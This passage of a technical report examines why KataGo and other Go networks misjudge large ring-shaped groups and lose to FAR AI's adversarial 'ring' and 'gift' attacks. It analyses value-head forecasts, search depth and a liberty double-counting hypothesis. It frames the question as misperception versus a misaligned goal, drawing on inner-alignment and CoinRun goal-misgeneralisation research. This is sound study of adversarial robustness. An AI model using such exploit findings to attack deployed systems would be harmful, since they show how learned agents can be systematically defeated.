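This report has so far treated the estimated chance of winning as a belief about the position, but it can also look like a goal. KataGo's search favors positions that the value head rates highly, so if the value head gives a high rating to positions with a doomed ring, KataGo will steer toward them. Steven Byrnes's post *My AGI threat model: misaligned model-based RL agent* supports this objection. It covers systems that choose plans using a learned value function, which estimates future reward. Byrnes defines such a system as having an inner alignment problem if its value function doesn't accurately represent the reward it can expect. By that definition, KataGo's error about rings is an alignment failure.

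CoinRun shows that the worry is justified. The agent was trained with a critic, which estimates future reward and is the counterpart of KataGo's value head. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the agent had learned to move right, though the reward came only from coins.

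The value head is trained to predict the result of the game, but this is only weak evidence against a wrong goal, because a correct training target doesn't determine what the network will track when the usual signs of success no longer occur together. The CoinRun critic also learned from the correct reward.

The better reply is that KataGo's value head fails to predict the loss of the ring but does score it as a disaster. Its estimate collapses around the time of the capture, whereas the CoinRun critic's estimate does not depend on the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding what earns reward. On that division, KataGo's error is about what will happen to the stones, not about what earns reward. Its evaluations are also good enough in ordinary games to make it superhuman, which would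 be surprising if they tracked something much different from winning.

Besides rings, KataGo had trouble with large groups of other shapes and with the passing trick. FAR AI later found a "gift" attack, with no ring in it, that makes KataGo give away two stones for no apparent reason. The attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 network using 512 visits a move. These failures have little in common, and it is hard to think of one alternative goal that would explain them all. Several separate blind spots seem more likely, but the argument from a single, isolated error in the value head is weaker than it first appears.

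The reply also can't rule out one kind of proxy. Suppose the network has learned to treat a group as safe when every stretch of it looks well connected, a rule that might work almost all the time in self-play. Good connections could be called a proxy for being alive, but the rule could equally be called a bad way of judging life and death. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in agents that set themselves targets. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, and an agent that judges badly will pursue bad targets, so better judgment reduces both kinds of failure. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict known answers, as KataGo's value head does.

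An experiment can still separate the cases that matter by changing only what the network represents about the ring's status, from alive to dead or unsettled, and leaving the rest of the network to respond. If the network misjudges rings but evaluates positions by who will win, its estimated chance of winning should fall and a defensive move should become more attractive. Correcting how the CoinRun critic represents the coin's location, by contrast, wouldn't help if the critic has learned to value the wall. Replacing the value head's output with the true chance of winning wouldn't separate the cases, because it would improve KataGo's play whether the original error was a false belief or a wrong goal.

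## What do the engine's own forecasts say while it is losing?

When KataGo loses to the ring trick, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until late in the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues found this by comparing both programs' forecasts turn by turn. If KataGo had detected the danger but was playing for something other than a win, it should have given itself a low chance of winning, so the forecasts point to a misjudgment. This evidence is stronger if the forecasts were wrong about the board at the time than if they were wrong only about how the game turned out.

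### Scoring the forecasts

The researchers scored each forecast by its binary cross-entropy, the kind of error that KataGo's value head learns to reduce in training. If KataGo puts its chance of winning at $p$, the penalty, called the prediction loss, is

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if KataGo wins}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if KataGo loses.}$$

A forecast of 50% costs 0.69 either way. A forecast of 99% costs only 0.01 if KataGo wins but 4.61 if it loses.

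If an engine always forecasts a 99% chance of winning and loses one game in a hundred, its average log loss is 0.056. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to the ring adversary. At that rate, always forecasting 99% would give an average log loss of 4.48, which is 80 times as high and much worse than the result of always forecasting 50%.

Wang and colleagues plotted KataGo's average penalty over the course of games it lost to the adversary, games it won against the adversary, and, as a baseline, games it played against itself. Self-play games begin roughly even, so the penalty should start near 0.69 and shrink as one side pulls ahead. In the games KataGo won against the adversary, a forecast of 99% was right and drew almost no penalty. In the games it lost, the penalty stayed high for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

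This late drop doesn't show that the engine foresaw the capture, because play often continues long after it. The collapse also comes at a different point in each game, so the average falls more smoothly than a single forecast does. Sorting games by result makes any forecaster look worse, since even a well-founded 99% forecast is penalized heavily in the one game in a hundred that goes the other way, but here the engine lost nearly all the games.

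A more serious problem is that the penalty compares each forecast with the final result, so KataGo is also penalized for forecasts it made while the ring could still be saved. The most informative forecasts are those made after the ring could no longer be saved.

### Forecasts after the ring is lost

In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost while using 1,600 visits, Wang and colleagues found that the last position from which it could have won came about six moves before the capture, on average. If the forecast typically collapses one move before the capture, KataGo still predicts a high chance of winning for several moves after it can no longer save the game. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of games.

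One of Kellin Pelrine's games suggests a much longer gap. By move 189 of his even game against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo, nothing could save the engine's ring, though it still had several liberties. The engine played on until Pelrine captured the ring at move 237, and then resigned. Engines usually resign when their estimated chance of winning falls below a preset level, so this engine's estimate probably stayed reasonably high for nearly fifty moves after the game was decided.

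In a game that FAR AI documents, KataGo's forecast of its chance of winning was below 1% immediately after its ring was captured and stayed there until the end. The value head therefore rates the position as lost once the ring is gone. If it gives KataGo a 99% chance shortly before the capture, that forecast must depend on the ring surviving, not on KataGo's usual large lead being enough to win without it.

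### Swings during a ko fight

That game, which Wang and colleagues selected at random, was less straightforward than most. They plotted both programs' forecasts for part of it. KataGo played White with 4,096 visits a move, and a ko fight began late in the game. In a ko, each side could keep recapturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing at once. A player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer.

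KataGo's forecast reversed five times in 24 moves, according to FAR AI:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning | Penalty, given that it lost |
|---|---|---|
| 248 | 91% | 2.41 |
| 250 | below 1% | 0.01 or less |
| 254 | above 99% | more than 4.6 |
| 266 | below 1% | 0.01 or less |
| 268 | 99% | 4.61 |
| 272 | below 1% | 0.01 or less |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points, after another 74 moves.

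These swings are harder to interpret than steady overconfidence. A ko can reverse a game within a couple of turns if a player ignores a threat that needed an answer. An experienced Go player commenting on the article by Gleave and colleagues also observed that the adversary often reaches a winning position, then loses and regains it several times. The player's explanation was that KataGo rarely takes advantage of these mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Some of KataGo's high forecasts in this game may therefore have been correct, and only an expert judging each position could tell which.

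The ko is probably not the root cause. KataGo's creator, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, wrote that kos and large capturing races can both be hard for Go programs, but that neither explains these blunders. As far as he knew, the problem was specifically groups that wrap back on themselves.

### The adversary's forecasts

The adversary's own forecasts changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. Its network is far smaller, so a network doesn't need KataGo's size to avoid such extreme errors. The comparison is clearer for the passing trick, where Wang and colleagues measured both programs' errors at the adversary's second-to-last move. KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically off by about 223 points, and the adversary's by about 2. The adversary put its chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true rate of 98.8%. Wang and colleagues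 concluded that neural networks can in principle forecast these games, and conjectured that KataGo failed because the games were so unlike those it had trained on.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to KataGo, because the adversary's value head was trained on games in which KataGo kept falling for the trick. It could predict a win from KataGo's habits without judging the ring correctly, so its forecasts are a better guide to who will win than to whether the ring is alive. The researchers suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too, which may be one reason it fails to capture some of them.

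### Breaking the ring

Editing the board gives more direct evidence of what misleads KataGo. Wu described the results of such edits in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack. He was answering a reader who doubted that loops could be the whole explanation, since KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that it solves them when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one. He illustrated this with three cases:

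- In case A, a group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself. KataGo consistently misjudges positions of this type.
- In cases B and C, the enemy group is just as thoroughly surrounded, but the group around it doesn't link back to itself. KataGo has no trouble with these.

A wall can enclose a group without forming a connected loop because stones connect along the lines of the board but not diagonally. At the break, two stones of the wall are diagonal to each other, and two enemy stones, one inside the wall and one outside, occupy the other two points of the same small square. Go players call this a crosscut. The enemy stones are also diagonal to each other, so the inner stones can't connect to their allies there and remain shut in.

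The pattern held whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. This counts against the idea that KataGo is playing for points or territory, because that wouldn't explain why the engine forecasts a win when the surrounding group forms a loop but evaluates the position correctly when it doesn't. The correct evaluations in cases B and C also show that the value head can correctly evaluate a large group wrapped around enemy stones, as long as the group doesn't form a loop.

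Wu gave no figures, and moving stones can change more than the loop. To control for this, Wang and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical positions in which every group had the same liberties and status. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo can also misjudge an incomplete loop. It did so in the game that the team's expert annotated, where the ring was missing one stone, and the researchers think its network probably treats such near-rings as closed. Wu's crosscuts break the loop differently, because enemy stones occupy the points that would have connected it.

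If KataGo mistakes doomed rings for living ones, it should also rate its own chances too low when the ring belongs to its opponent. *Potential rank inflation on OGS* offers some anecdotal support for this. One player noticed that KataGo would start a complicated ko fight or play elsewhere instead of killing a large ring of the adversary's. Another replied that a network that hasn't learned to evaluate rings should err in both directions, just as some programs both run from ladders that work and avoid ladders that don't. Indifference to its own stones wouldn't explain why KataGo fails to capture its opponent's.

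### The same forecasts from other engines

Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, looking at both the moves they proposed and their estimates of who would win. All three misjudged the rings "very massively".

The adversary's poor record against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo doesn't contradict this, because an engine can misjudge a ring completely and still escape the trap by luck. The commenter on the article by Gleave and colleagues says the engines make the same errors in the same final positions but differ in how they choose among moves that look almost equally good. One of those moves may happen to spoil the adversary's plan during the long build-up, even though the engine never detects a threat.

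Wu tested only convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. He said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer later trained through self-play for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* made the same kind of error. With 512 visits, it misjudged even a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board.

### Could the danger register somewhere else in the network?

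KataGo's value head learned to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself. If both sides treat a doomed ring as alive, the side that could capture it may never try, and the ring's owner may go on to win. A forecast of 99% could then be fair for self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who goes for the capture. One could test this by letting KataGo finish such games against itself. Even if the forecast proved accurate there, it would be accurate only because both players misjudged the ring in the same way.

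The forecasts rule out a network that detects the danger and reports it, but they can't show whether an earlier layer detects it and later layers lose the information. Training normally discourages this, because the value head's error shrinks when it uses any information that helps predict the result. But large rings in real danger seldom occur in self-play, so training would have done little to connect such a signal to the output.

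The plotted forecasts also don't show whether the value head rated the saving move slightly higher than the blunder, because they follow the moves that KataGo actually played. Such a difference would suggest an override like the one in the chess network, whose value head usually favoured the winning move that its policy head had dropped. But once the ring can't be saved, there is no better move for the policy head to drop, and a forecast of 99% is wrong. If an earlier layer does detect the danger, that information isn't reaching the value head, and KataGo's search can use only the network's outputs.

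## Does the engine save the group once it sees the danger?

KataGo's search can make up for some of what its network misses. The network rates the position as lost once the ring has been captured, so a search that reads as far as the capture can find the danger that the network missed in the current position. If KataGo then defends the ring, it already had an objective that the capture would damage, and it blundered because it hadn't foreseen the capture. If its objective had nothing to do with the ring, finding the capture wouldn't change its move. More search is a useful test because it changes neither the network nor the objective.

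### Why search is slow to find the saving move

Even with the right objective, search corrects the network slowly. Suppose the blunder and the saving move both look like near-certain wins, and the policy head gives the saving move a probability of only 0.1%. Until the search has tried a move, KataGo has to guess its value. In the version that Wu describes, the guess is the average value of the current position minus up to 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The saving move starts with that handicap, and only its exploration bonus can lift it. The search gets round to it when roughly

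$$1.1\times 0.001\times\sqrt{T} > 0.2$$

where $T$ is the number of visits so far. That takes about 33,000 visits. Discovering that the favoured move loses doesn't shorten the wait much, because the guess for untried moves falls along with it.

The policy head may also give low probabilities to the opponent's capturing moves, which would hinder the search in the same way. Later versions of KataGo use different constants, but the principle is the same.

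### Positions where one move still saves the game

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but Wang and colleagues give three reasons why this might not reflect better judgment. As KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo's play differs more from the play the adversary was trained against. KataGo might also form fewer rings. They compare this last possibility to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

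The adversary's poor predictions mattered in some games. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of the nine it had already trapped the ring and had a forced win. KataGo had missed its last chance in those games too, and it escaped only because the adversary then made a mistake. When the researchers let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy head, it found the winning move in all five positions, although it needed between 10 and 100,000 visits of simulated search. KataGo's wins in these games are therefore weak evidence of how well it judged the ring.

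Testing KataGo on fixed positions, where it only has to pick a move, avoids these problems. The ring is already on the board, so a tendency to avoid forming rings can't help, and there is no adversary whose predictions might fail.

The team's Go expert studied games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move. In each game, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play on both sides. Its opponent was an older version of the ring adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. He chose ten positions in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut. In many others, KataGo can postpone the decision without changing it by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. They did the same with six positions in which the capture came three moves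 after the mistake.

| KataGo's visits | Ten positions: saving move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six three-move traps: saving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo saved the game in eight of the ten positions and five of the six. Only the amount of reading had changed, so it's hard to argue that the engine's goal gave no weight to saving the ring in those positions.

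The zeros in the top row slightly exaggerate the contrast. The expert picked these positions because KataGo had misplayed them at 1,600 visits, and its search is partly random, so a second search of the same size might have saved a game or two. Randomness also shows up in larger searches. In one position, KataGo found the saving move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the saving move at 250,000. Luck could explain the two successes at 5,000 visits, but probably not the thirteen at 500,000.

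The results also don't look much like the override in the chess network, where the value head usually preferred the winning move and an ordinary self-play search almost always found it. If KataGo's value head preferred the saving move, a few thousand visits should usually be enough to find it. At 5,000 visits, KataGo found it in two of the ten positions and in none of the three-move traps. The self-play searches in Wu's main run were even smaller, so if these positions had come up in that training, the search would probably have trained the policy head to blunder. There may still be an override in the two positions that KataGo solved quickly.

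### Traps that a search should be able to read

The three-move traps are the best evidence that KataGo's problem isn't only a lack of depth. A search that gave every plausible move a fair share of visits would find a capture three moves away almost at once. KataGo missed all six with 5,000 visits and four of them with 100,000. In one trap, it still failed with a million visits, enough to try 100 different moves at each of three turns. It found the answer there with 2.5 million visits and with 10 million. The capture was always within the search's reach, but the network's outputs directed the visits to other moves.

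*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* found that the gift attack loses its effect faster than ring attacks do as KataGo searches more. In the gift attack, KataGo's mistake shows up in the network's evaluation after only two or three moves. Ring traps usually take longer to close, and until they do, the search keeps reaching positions in which the ring is doomed but the network still rates it as safe.

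The traps that beat a deep search were also deeper, so the adversary may have learned to set deeper ones. Wang and colleagues measured depth by counting the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the group until its capture. They compared 25 games that KataGo lost to the older adversary while using 1,600 visits with 25 that it lost to the fully trained adversary while using 10 million. The average rose from 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) against the older adversary to 8.36 (2.69) against the fully trained one. A t-test gives $p = 0.0143$, so if the true averages were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 70 such comparisons. With samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be between half a move and three and a half moves.

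Both the adversary and KataGo differ between the two sets, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of KataGo's search. The researchers think the adversary came to favour deeper traps during its extra training against stronger searches. But KataGo's search would also have filtered the sample, because a trap that KataGo escapes doesn't appear among its losses. They consider this filter too weak to matter much, since the adversary still won most of its games. They may be underestimating it, because six of the 25 traps in the low-search set were three moves deep, while none in the high-search set was less than five moves deep, which is the pattern a filter would produce.

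In the hardest test, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, again at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

These five positions are the hardest to reconcile with the view that KataGo would save its ring if it detected the danger, since nobody has found a search large enough to make it do so. An engine that placed no value on the ring would behave the same way. But KataGo did switch to defending in most of the easier positions, and a network that misjudges rings can misdirect even a huge search. If the five traps were about eight moves deep, a billion visits would be enough to try 13 moves at every turn, so depth alone seems an unlikely explanation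 here too. Forcing the search to examine the capturing sequence and checking whether KataGo then defends could settle the matter.

The evidence from fixed positions has other limits. One expert selected all 21 positions by hand because each takes so much analysis. In the main set he also favoured positions with clear answers, and KataGo may need more or less search in less clear ones. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the evidence doesn't establish that a typical rescue takes 500,000 visits.

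### Could KataGo be playing for points or safety?

KataGo's switch to the saving move shows that the capture counts against its goal, but not that its goal is to win. An engine that sought only to maximize points would also save the ring once it foresaw the capture. Maximizing points can't explain the blunder by itself, though, because KataGo lost the five games behind the billion-visit test by between 97.5 and 189.5 points, according to FAR AI.

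KataGo does give some weight to points, though. *gtp_example.cfg*, the sample settings file that comes with the program, gives winning a weight of 1.0 and splits the points term into two parts. The first, weighted 0.10, measures the margin from an even score. The second, weighted 0.30, measures it from a centre near the margin that KataGo predicts. These two weights were different in January 2020, when lightvector gave them in *A new run of KataGo released* as 0.2 and 0.2 for play and 0.0 and 0.4 for training. He told a user who had raised the second weight to 0.5 that this put a lot of weight on the score compared with winning.

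The points term exists mainly for people who use KataGo to analyse games or play with a handicap. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, explains that the term helps KataGo find strong moves when it is far behind, a situation in which other engines trained in the same style do badly.

In a game that KataGo believes it has won, this secondary aim can decide the move. With the training weight of 0.4, one extra point near the expected margin is worth

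$$0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{19}\approx 0.013$$

and one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. Suppose a defensive move costs $k$ points compared with the best move elsewhere, for a small $k$, and raises the estimated chance of winning by $\Delta p$. KataGo should prefer to defend only if

$$2\,\Delta p > 0.013\,k$$

If KataGo puts its chance of winning at 99.5%, a defensive move can add at most half a percentage point, which is worth less than one point on the board. KataGo would be right to take the point if that estimate were accurate.

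If the network gave the ring an even chance of dying, and the game depended on it, a move that made the ring safe would add almost 50 percentage points to the estimated chance of winning. When KataGo is ahead, no gain in score, however large, can be worth more than 20 percentage points, so it would defend. Its preference for a higher score affects how it uses a spare move, but it treats the move as spare because the network misjudges the ring's safety.

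KataGo's creator suspects that engines which push hard for a bigger margin are easier to exploit because they ignore more of the opponent's moves. An attacker who gets several moves in a row can do a lot of damage around a ring.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that, instead of defending, the engine often plays small, slack moves like those AlphaGo made when it rated itself far ahead. These moves would be odd for an engine trying to maximize territory, because they give away points. They would also be odd for one that put safety above all else, because its biggest group is surrounded and could be made safe. They make more sense if the engine rates the game as already decided, with hardly any move affecting the result.

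Overconfidence can reduce the search that might have corrected it. KataGo's sample settings cut its search by up to 60% when it is winning easily, so that human opponents don't have to wait as long. The file includes a recommendation to turn this off for controlled matches. But a bot on a public server that keeps the setting will search less because it has misjudged its ring.

A habit can also protect an engine that doesn't recognise the danger. The weak early checkpoint cp39, which often survived the attack on large groups, had only six blocks of layers. It kept capturing stones the adversary had left in atari, even when it had no need to and could have gained more points elsewhere. The adversary's win rate against cp39 fell but never reached zero, which is about what one would expect if cp39 was defending out of habit.

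If KataGo were losing because it chose safe moves over winning ones, some of its losses should show overly cautious play. The expert looked for this in games from throughout the adversary's training, reviewing five against each of four versions of KataGo at about ten stages. He found that the patched KataGo had misjudged a decisive capture in every game it lost, and had never simply played too cautiously and lost without a fight.

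## Why would a network misjudge a group that closes on itself?

The best-known explanation is a guess by Wu, KataGo's creator. He compares the way a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points to a game of telephone. He thinks the network adds up liberties or eyes as the information spreads, using a method that works for nearly every group in ordinary Go but fails for a large ring.

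### Passing counts from stone to stone

Suppose some of the network's channels carry running totals of liberties along a group, with a separate total for each direction. A stone with one liberty of its own and a friendly stone on either side might receive a total of 3 from the east and 1 from the west. The network adds the stone's own liberty to each total before passing it on, so it passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east. At that stone, the count for the whole group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

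To write this as a rule, let $\ell_j$ be the number of liberties next to stone $j$, with any liberty that touches several stones of the group credited to only one of them. The total that passes from stone $j$ to a neighbouring stone $i$ is

$$m_{j\to i}^{(t+1)}=\ell_j+\sum_{k\in N(j),\;k\neq i} m_{k\to j}^{(t)}$$

where $N(j)$ is the set of stones directly connected to $j$, and $t$ counts the steps. All the totals start at zero. After $T$ steps, the count at stone $i$ is

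$$C_i=\ell_i+\sum_{j\in N(i)} m_{j\to i}^{(T)}$$

The condition $k\neq i$ stops a total from going straight back to the stone it came from.

With enough steps, this rule gives the right answer for any group shaped like a tree, with branches but no closed loops. Each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route, and the totals stop growing once they have come in from the ends of all the branches. On a ring, a total that leaves a stone heading east eventually comes back from the west with that stone's liberties already included, and the rule adds them again. Posting as lightvector, Wu described the method as walking along the group in every direction and counting until the group ends, which never happens on a ring.

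The worked example is a ring of 20 stones, such as the outline of a six-by-six square, with four liberties, one at every fifth stone. The table gives the count at a stone two places from one liberty and three from the next. In the middle column, a cut between two stones turns the ring into a chain, and this stone is third from one end.

| Steps in each direction | Count on the opened ring | Count on the closed ring |
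|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

The true count is 4 in both cases. After 40 steps, the totals have gone round the closed ring twice in each direction, so the rule has counted every liberty four times. A stone with a liberty of its own would have a total of 17. A network with 20 blocks, each with two three-by-three layers, has about 40 layers for these steps.

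The count for the closed ring is right at ten steps only because the totals from the two directions have just met on the far side. The network can't avoid the error by always stopping at ten steps, because the right stopping point depends on the length of the ring. In a straight chain of 20 stones, a total needs 19 steps to get from one end to the other, and by then the count for a 20-stone ring has nearly doubled. Under this rule, any network deep enough to count long chains will overcount rings.

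An error of this size would be fatal in a capturing race. If the enemy stones around the ring have six liberties, the ring loses the race even when its owner moves first. An engine that counts 16 liberties for the ring will act as if it has plenty of moves to spare and can play elsewhere.

This model is deliberately simple. Training sets each layer's weights separately, so a real network needn't repeat the same addition 40 times, and it could weaken the totals as they travel. Wu proposed the mechanism but had not found it in a network. One way to test the model is to lengthen the ring while keeping the number of liberties and steps fixed. The error should shrink, because the totals make fewer trips round the ring. A ring of 40 stones with four liberties would get a count of about 8 instead of 16.

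Small loops are easier for the network because a few layers are enough to cover the whole ring of stones around a one-point eye. These shapes are also very common in training, and the network has to recognise them to tell whether a group has two eyes.

### Why learn the wrong concept?

For Go players, a group's liberties form a set. The number of liberties of a group $G$ is the size of that set:

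$$L(G)=\bigl|\{\,p : p \text{ is empty and next to a stone of } G\,\}\bigr|$$

The set of a group's liberties contains each empty point once, no matter how many of the group's stones it touches or what route one takes to reach it. The network may instead have learned the running sum of liberties, with some correction for empty points that touch the group on more than one side. The two methods give the same count for every group without a large loop. Wu finds the set more elegant mathematically but thinks the sum is easier to compute because it needs less memory.

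Programmers make the same mistake when they write a program to explore a network of connected points and forget to keep a list of the points it has already visited. The code is shorter and works on trees, but when it meets a loop it keeps revisiting the same points. To count a ring's liberties correctly, KataGo would need to label its totals with the liberties, or the parts of the ring, that they already include. Those labels would take up channels that KataGo could use for something else.

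Training would have to reward that effort, and Wu thinks it rarely did. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to be reported in the Go news. Even at one in a thousand, the 4.2 million games of his original training run would have contained only about 4,200 examples. If the network gave a doomed ring's owner a 99% chance of winning on every turn of all those games, its average prediction loss would rise by less than 0.005. For comparison, always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

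Even those examples wouldn't all penalise the mistake. As lightvector points out, many large rings are alive, partly because some eyes that would be useless in an ordinary group work in a ring. In those cases the network predicts the right result even though it counts wrongly.

Wu is more than 70% confident in the general account, that a convolutional network with too few examples of rings learns a simpler method, though he allows that the details may be wrong. His test supports this account, because breaking the ring removes the misjudgment. An early training result also supports it. After KataGo began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, its predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that such positions had been far rarer before.

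If he is right about the mechanism, KataGo's mistake is a misperception. The running sum is a wrong estimate of how safe the ring is, and the rest of the network treats the ring like any group with that many liberties. But the explanation doesn't depend on a literal count of liberties, and there is good reason to think that something else goes wrong in KataGo's case.

### KataGo already has the liberty count

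KataGo's input marks groups with three or fewer liberties, so the network has to judge the count itself only when there are four or more. A miscount could explain why it treats the ring as safe while six or seven liberties remain, but it can't easily explain the last few moves before the capture.

In the three-move traps that Wang and colleagues tested, the opponent needs only two moves to capture the ring after KataGo's mistake. The opponent can fill only one liberty per move, so the ring can have no more than two or three liberties when KataGo makes its choice. If the ring is solidly connected, the input marks the whole of it. KataGo still chose a wrong move in all six traps with 5,000 visits. (If its parts are only loosely joined, the input treats them as separate groups, and the argument is weaker.)

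Wu has also reported that giving a Go program these liberty counts as input removes its blind spots about running short of liberties, as far as he can tell, although it may still misjudge a group's status. The ring blunder persisted even with these inputs. KataGo's network might compute an inflated liberty total alongside the correct mark, but it would then have to use that total to judge something the mark doesn't show, most likely whether the group will live.

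Leela Zero lacks these inputs, and it does make literal counting errors. Its users have found positions in which the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a particular move would put it there. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player describes a handicap game against another program, PhoenixGo, in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% while missing the danger of filling its own liberty. Raising its search to 10,000 positions didn't help.

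These errors complicate Wu's hypothesis. He has said that networks count liberties well on small groups but have trouble with large ones, often shaped like sea urchins. Such groups need not contain a loop, so the passing rule should count their liberties correctly. Wu interprets Leela Zero's mistakes as a sign that networks accumulate rules of thumb that almost always work, instead of learning a correct general method. Double counting on rings may be only one of several ways these rules fail.

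### Fighting liberties and eyes

Wu uses "fighting liberties" to mean the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. This number decides a fight, so a strong player rarely cares about the literal number of liberties. Suppose a group has two literal liberties. One is an eye, which the opponent can fill only last. The other is an outside point where an enemy stone would itself be in atari, so the opponent must first play a connecting move to make it safe. The capture takes three moves (the connection, the outside liberty and finally the eye), so the group has three fighting liberties.

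The fighting count can also depend on the enemy group. A group might have four fighting liberties in a race against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the opponent's extra moves are necessary in only one of the fights. If there is a ko, the count may not be a whole number. Wu expects the network to track something like this fighting count, which would explain how KataGo can receive the literal count as input and still misjudge the race. A running sum of fighting liberties would go wrong on a ring in the same way as a running sum of literal ones.

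Such a vague quantity is hard to look for in a network's activations, so Wu recommends studying eyes instead. The network needs to count eyes only up to two, and a group with two eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has one eye, and the network passes eye counts along the stones by the same rule. After 20 steps, the network has counted the same eye twice, once from each direction. It would then rate the ring as alive, even if the opponent is about to capture it.

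An inflated liberty count wouldn't always have this effect. If a ring has no eyes and every enemy group around it has two, extra liberties only postpone its capture. A network could count 16 liberties for the ring and still correctly predict that it will die. Errors about eyes should therefore be more consistent than errors about liberties, whose effect depends on the rest of the position. Wu says everything he has seen of the networks' outputs suggests that they misjudge eyes on rings the same way they misjudge liberties.

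In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he emphasises a somewhat different problem with eyes. He says people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake, but he attributes it partly to a shortage of examples and partly to a rule of thumb for recognising false eyes. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it aren't all connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill it. Players usually check the four points diagonal to the eye and treat it as false if the opponent controls two or more.

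The rule fails when a group forms a loop. The stones on either side of the apparently false eye may connect the long way round, and then the opponent can't capture one side separately. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group lives with two eyes that both look false. Humans also find this confusing at first, though they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

This rule of thumb errs in the opposite direction from double counting. It would make a living ring look dead, whereas KataGo loses to the ring trick because a dying ring looks alive. Unlike double counting, false eyes can't by themselves account for a 99% forecast shortly before the capture, but they may help explain why networks judge loops badly in general.

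### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's explanation assumes that information travels from neighbour to neighbour. KataGo's whole-board averages would be little help in counting a ring's liberties, since they don't show which liberties belong to which group. A transformer doesn't depend on neighbours in this way, so if convolution were the cause, a transformer trained like KataGo should judge rings correctly. Researchers at FAR AI tested this in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type developed for images, and training the new network from scratch on its own self-play games.

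FAR AI's *Vision transformer* estimates the transformer's rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, about level with the best professionals. With twice as many visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, then lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening that has troubled other Go programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, which the transformer won by four points.

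The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. The original ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After the researchers retrained the adversary against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same setting. The transformer could not stop his attack after move 208 and resigned at move 244.

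In one of the retrained adversary's wins, the transformer closed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it seven moves later. A human would normally save the ring by capturing those stones. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a second group there, and by move 283 nothing could save the ring. This suggests that the transformer made the first capture for some reason other than recognising that the ring was in danger.

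The researchers conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. A network can indeed misjudge rings without convolution, but convolution could still make the mistake more likely. The transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training, less than 3% as much as the KataGo network that the original adversary attacked, so it had probably encountered far fewer rings. The researchers allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. Retraining the adversary took about 400 GPU-days, so this attack used much more compute relative to its target's training than the one on KataGo did.

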